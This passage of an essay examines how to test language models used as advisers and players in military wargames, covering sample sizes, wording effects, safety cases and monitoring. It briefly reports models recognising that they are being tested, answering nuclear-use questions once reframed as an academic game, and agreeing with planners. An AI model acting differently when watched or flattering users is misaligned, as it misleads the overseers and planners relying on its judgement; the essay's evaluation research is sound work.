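The score doesn't distinguish important differences from minor ones. Two GPT-4 recommendations scored 0.73, although both proposed talks with China and an approach to the United Nations. One also proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. A president might see both as the same cautious policy, or might think only one risked a clash. The newer benchmark avoids this problem by offering fixed options, but it excludes advice that isn't on the list.

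### What a convincing test would need

Testers should first state how large an error they can tolerate, because that determines how much evidence they need. Suppose a planner wants a model to estimate how often expert teams would open fire and can accept an error of 10 percentage points. The model should pass only if the results rule out a larger error. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. It prevents testers from concluding that the model matches the experts just because a small study failed to detect a difference.

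If about half the teams open fire, and the model has played so many games that its own rate is known almost exactly, the remaining uncertainty comes from the $n$ human teams. The usual 90% interval for such a test extends either side of the estimated gap by

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

With 48 teams, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way. Even a model that matched the experts exactly would fail, because the interval would extend beyond the 10-point difference the planner could accept. With about 270 teams, such a model would pass nine times in ten. At the team size used in the carrier game, this would require roughly 1,200 experts for one version of one scenario.

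Short questions would be cheaper to validate. If 100 experts each answered the 76 escalation scenarios alone, researchers could estimate the share choosing each option to within about 10 percentage points at worst. They could also measure how often experts agree with each other and how often they change their answers when asked again. This would be a good next step for the nuclear benchmark. However, officials answering a questionnaire alone may choose differently from a cabinet deciding together in a crisis.

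Longer games need a different comparison, which wargame designers could adapt from a training method that Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 2011. In that method, a model that imitates an expert acts on its own, and the expert is then asked what to do in the situations it reached. To test a model, designers would stop its game halfway, give its position to human teams, and compare what the teams and the model did next. If the model kept escalating from positions where most experts backed down, that would show an inability to recover that tests of single decisions can't reveal.

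A test also has to vary details that should make no difference, because results from a single version partly reflect its wording. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised one of two fictional countries competing for a resource. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model made one decision in the tenth, so any difference had to come from the language. Some models recommended a nuclear launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

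The wording can also reveal that a test is taking place. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes this problem for decisions about the use of force. Newer models often recognise tests of their conduct, so good results may partly be a response to being tested. Testers could compare their results with records of the model's use in ordinary staff work, where there are fewer signs of an evaluation.

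Fixed options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which neither of the original options allowed. A model that appeared to reject arms control may therefore have done so because conditional cooperation wasn't an option.

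Tests of reliability need unfamiliar cases, because a model may recall how a past crisis ended. League and Dawson, who found that a model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, suggest starting with an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step until the model stops following history. That would show how different a scenario must be before the model's choices begin to depend on the facts it is given. Secrecy also matters, because future models may train on published scenarios. Jensen and colleagues have published theirs so that others can check the work, but training on them would make them less useful as a test of new cases.

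The results apply only to the system that was tested. League and Dawson recommend using one fixed version of a model throughout a study, since a supplier's update could change its behaviour. A military could store its own copy of an open model, but might then be testing a weaker model than the one its commanders use. Jensen and colleagues add that instructions, documents and tools can change a model's behaviour, so each finished system needs its own evaluation. The human answers, which are expensive to collect, can be reused to test each new version, provided nobody leaks them.

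Decision quality, as distinct from fidelity to human judgement, is easiest to test in fields where researchers can calculate the best choice. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compares models' cybersecurity decisions with strategies optimised by a mathematical program. The models often found strong strategies, but small changes in how the problem was presented could lead them far from the best answer. Researchers can't calculate the best choice in a crisis, but they can still score the predictions of a model used as an adviser. If the model gives a 70% chance that the other side will withdraw, researchers can compare many such forecasts with what human opponents do in exercises.

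### From test results to a safety case

Even a good set of tests doesn't settle whether a particular use is safe enough. Scale AI's recommendations include repeating questions, shuffling the options and varying the countries, but it acknowledges that following them would not show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions.

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case to connect test results to a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument that shows how risks have been minimised to an appropriate level". A safety case for a model that advises in crises would have to state the model's task, the acceptable rate of each kind of error, the evidence, and what would happen if the model were wrong. An outside auditor should be able to rerun the tests and challenge each step of the argument.

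In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues describe many of the risks that a safety case would need to address. They reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames, paying special attention to open-ended games, where players can propose any move and a referee decides what follows. They think models are approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will eventually surpass it, which makes safety research more urgent. They call for research to make models' decisions easier to explain and check, rather than for a formal safety case.

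Two of their concerns are particularly relevant to military staffs. Models tend to agree with their users, so a model playing the enemy may confirm a planner's assumptions instead of exposing weak points. Models can also lose track of events in a long game. Matlin and colleagues found no standard method for evaluating models on long tasks that involve people, so an auditor would currently have to assess the test as well as the model.

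An audit is much easier when inspectors have something physical to measure, as arms control shows. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting whether a model will give dangerous advice.

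A safety case can rest on an argument that the model is unable to cause the harm, or that other controls would stop it, without proof that the model has good judgement. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a control of this kind. Separate monitors check an agent's actions against written rules about place, timing and content, and each blocked action comes with a reason that an auditor can inspect. In four out of five cases where the system refused an action, the agent still reached a permitted outcome.

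Monitors work best for rules that somebody can write down, such as a ban on entering a given zone. They offer little protection against bad advice that breaks no rule, such as advice to wait while 20 people drift towards a minefield.

Keeping a human in charge has a similar weakness. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, a person may formally authorise the use of force after the system has already shaped how they see the decision. If a model narrows 20 options to three and leaves out the best one, the commander can reject all three without learning that the best one existed. A safety case that relies on human approval should therefore include tests of people and model together, including how often people notice that the model has left something out.

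### Uses that need less proof

Armed forces are already using language models without evidence of this kind. Kekatos and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense listed uses for generative AI in 15 areas, including command and decision support. Its Thunderforge programme uses AI agents in planning campaigns, proposing courses of action, wargaming and allocating resources, starting with two combatant commands. In December 2025 the department, by then called the Department of War, issued a press release announcing a platform called GenAI.mil. At the US Army War College, some seminars in the 2026 academic year used language models to work out the results of players' moves more quickly, according to the college's journal *War Room* (2026).

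*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that AI companies' standard safety tests don't cover military decision support. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists.

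The case for narrower uses is strongest where people can easily spot and correct a model's errors. Panda and Reddie suggest having models draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players may ask, and look for contradictions before a game begins. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) starts from the shortage of experienced designers. NATO is experimenting with generated diplomatic incidents and ambiguous attacks to see how allies react, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

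A designer can discard an implausible scenario but may not notice that 50 plausible ones share the same plot. This is a real risk because models' answers tend to be similar. Designers could test for it by mixing scenarios from models and experts, hiding who wrote each one, and checking whether the models' scenarios lead players to consider a narrower range of actions.

Models can also challenge human players by suggesting what an opponent might do. To be useful, a model only has to include the opponent's eventual move among its suggestions, without estimating how likely that move was. Researchers could measure how often it does this and compare the result with the players' own lists. If the players' lists contain the opponent's move 60% of the time and adding the model's suggestions raises that to 80%, the model has helped, even if most of its suggestions were wrong.

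Deciding the results of players' moves is risky because a referee who treats every blockade as a success teaches players that blockades work. Matlin and colleagues warn that the risks grow when AI systems act as both players and referees, because fewer people can notice a mistake. The War College's use seems easier to defend, since it is part of a seminar where instructors can discuss doubtful rulings with the students.

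Panda and Reddie propose using models after a game to search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns, and for moments when players' stated reasons didn't fit their decisions. An analyst can check each finding against the transcript. Omissions are harder to detect, so somebody should also read a random sample of transcripts in full. If a model misses 10% of the important moments, a reader who finds 50 of them in the sample should expect the model to have missed about five.

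Some researchers would also let models stand in for people in early trials. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a view in recent papers that simulating people with models is easiest to defend for pilot studies and exploration, unless researchers have validated the model against the population it represents. A designer could have models play a new game 100 times to find broken rules or unused options, then invite human players for the real study. Even in these trials, models might make a game look dull that people would have played with more life.

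Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever conduct an open-ended wargame as professionals do. Cohen notes that human players bring grudges, preferences and poor memories. Ruling this out forever is too strong, because developers could train a model to forget or hold grudges, and researchers could test whether it did so as people do. Cohen is more persuasive about the purpose of professional games, which, as Panda and Reddie also argue, is often to study how people decide. If a ministry wants to learn how its own officials argue under pressure, those officials have to play, however accurately a model might predict their decisions.
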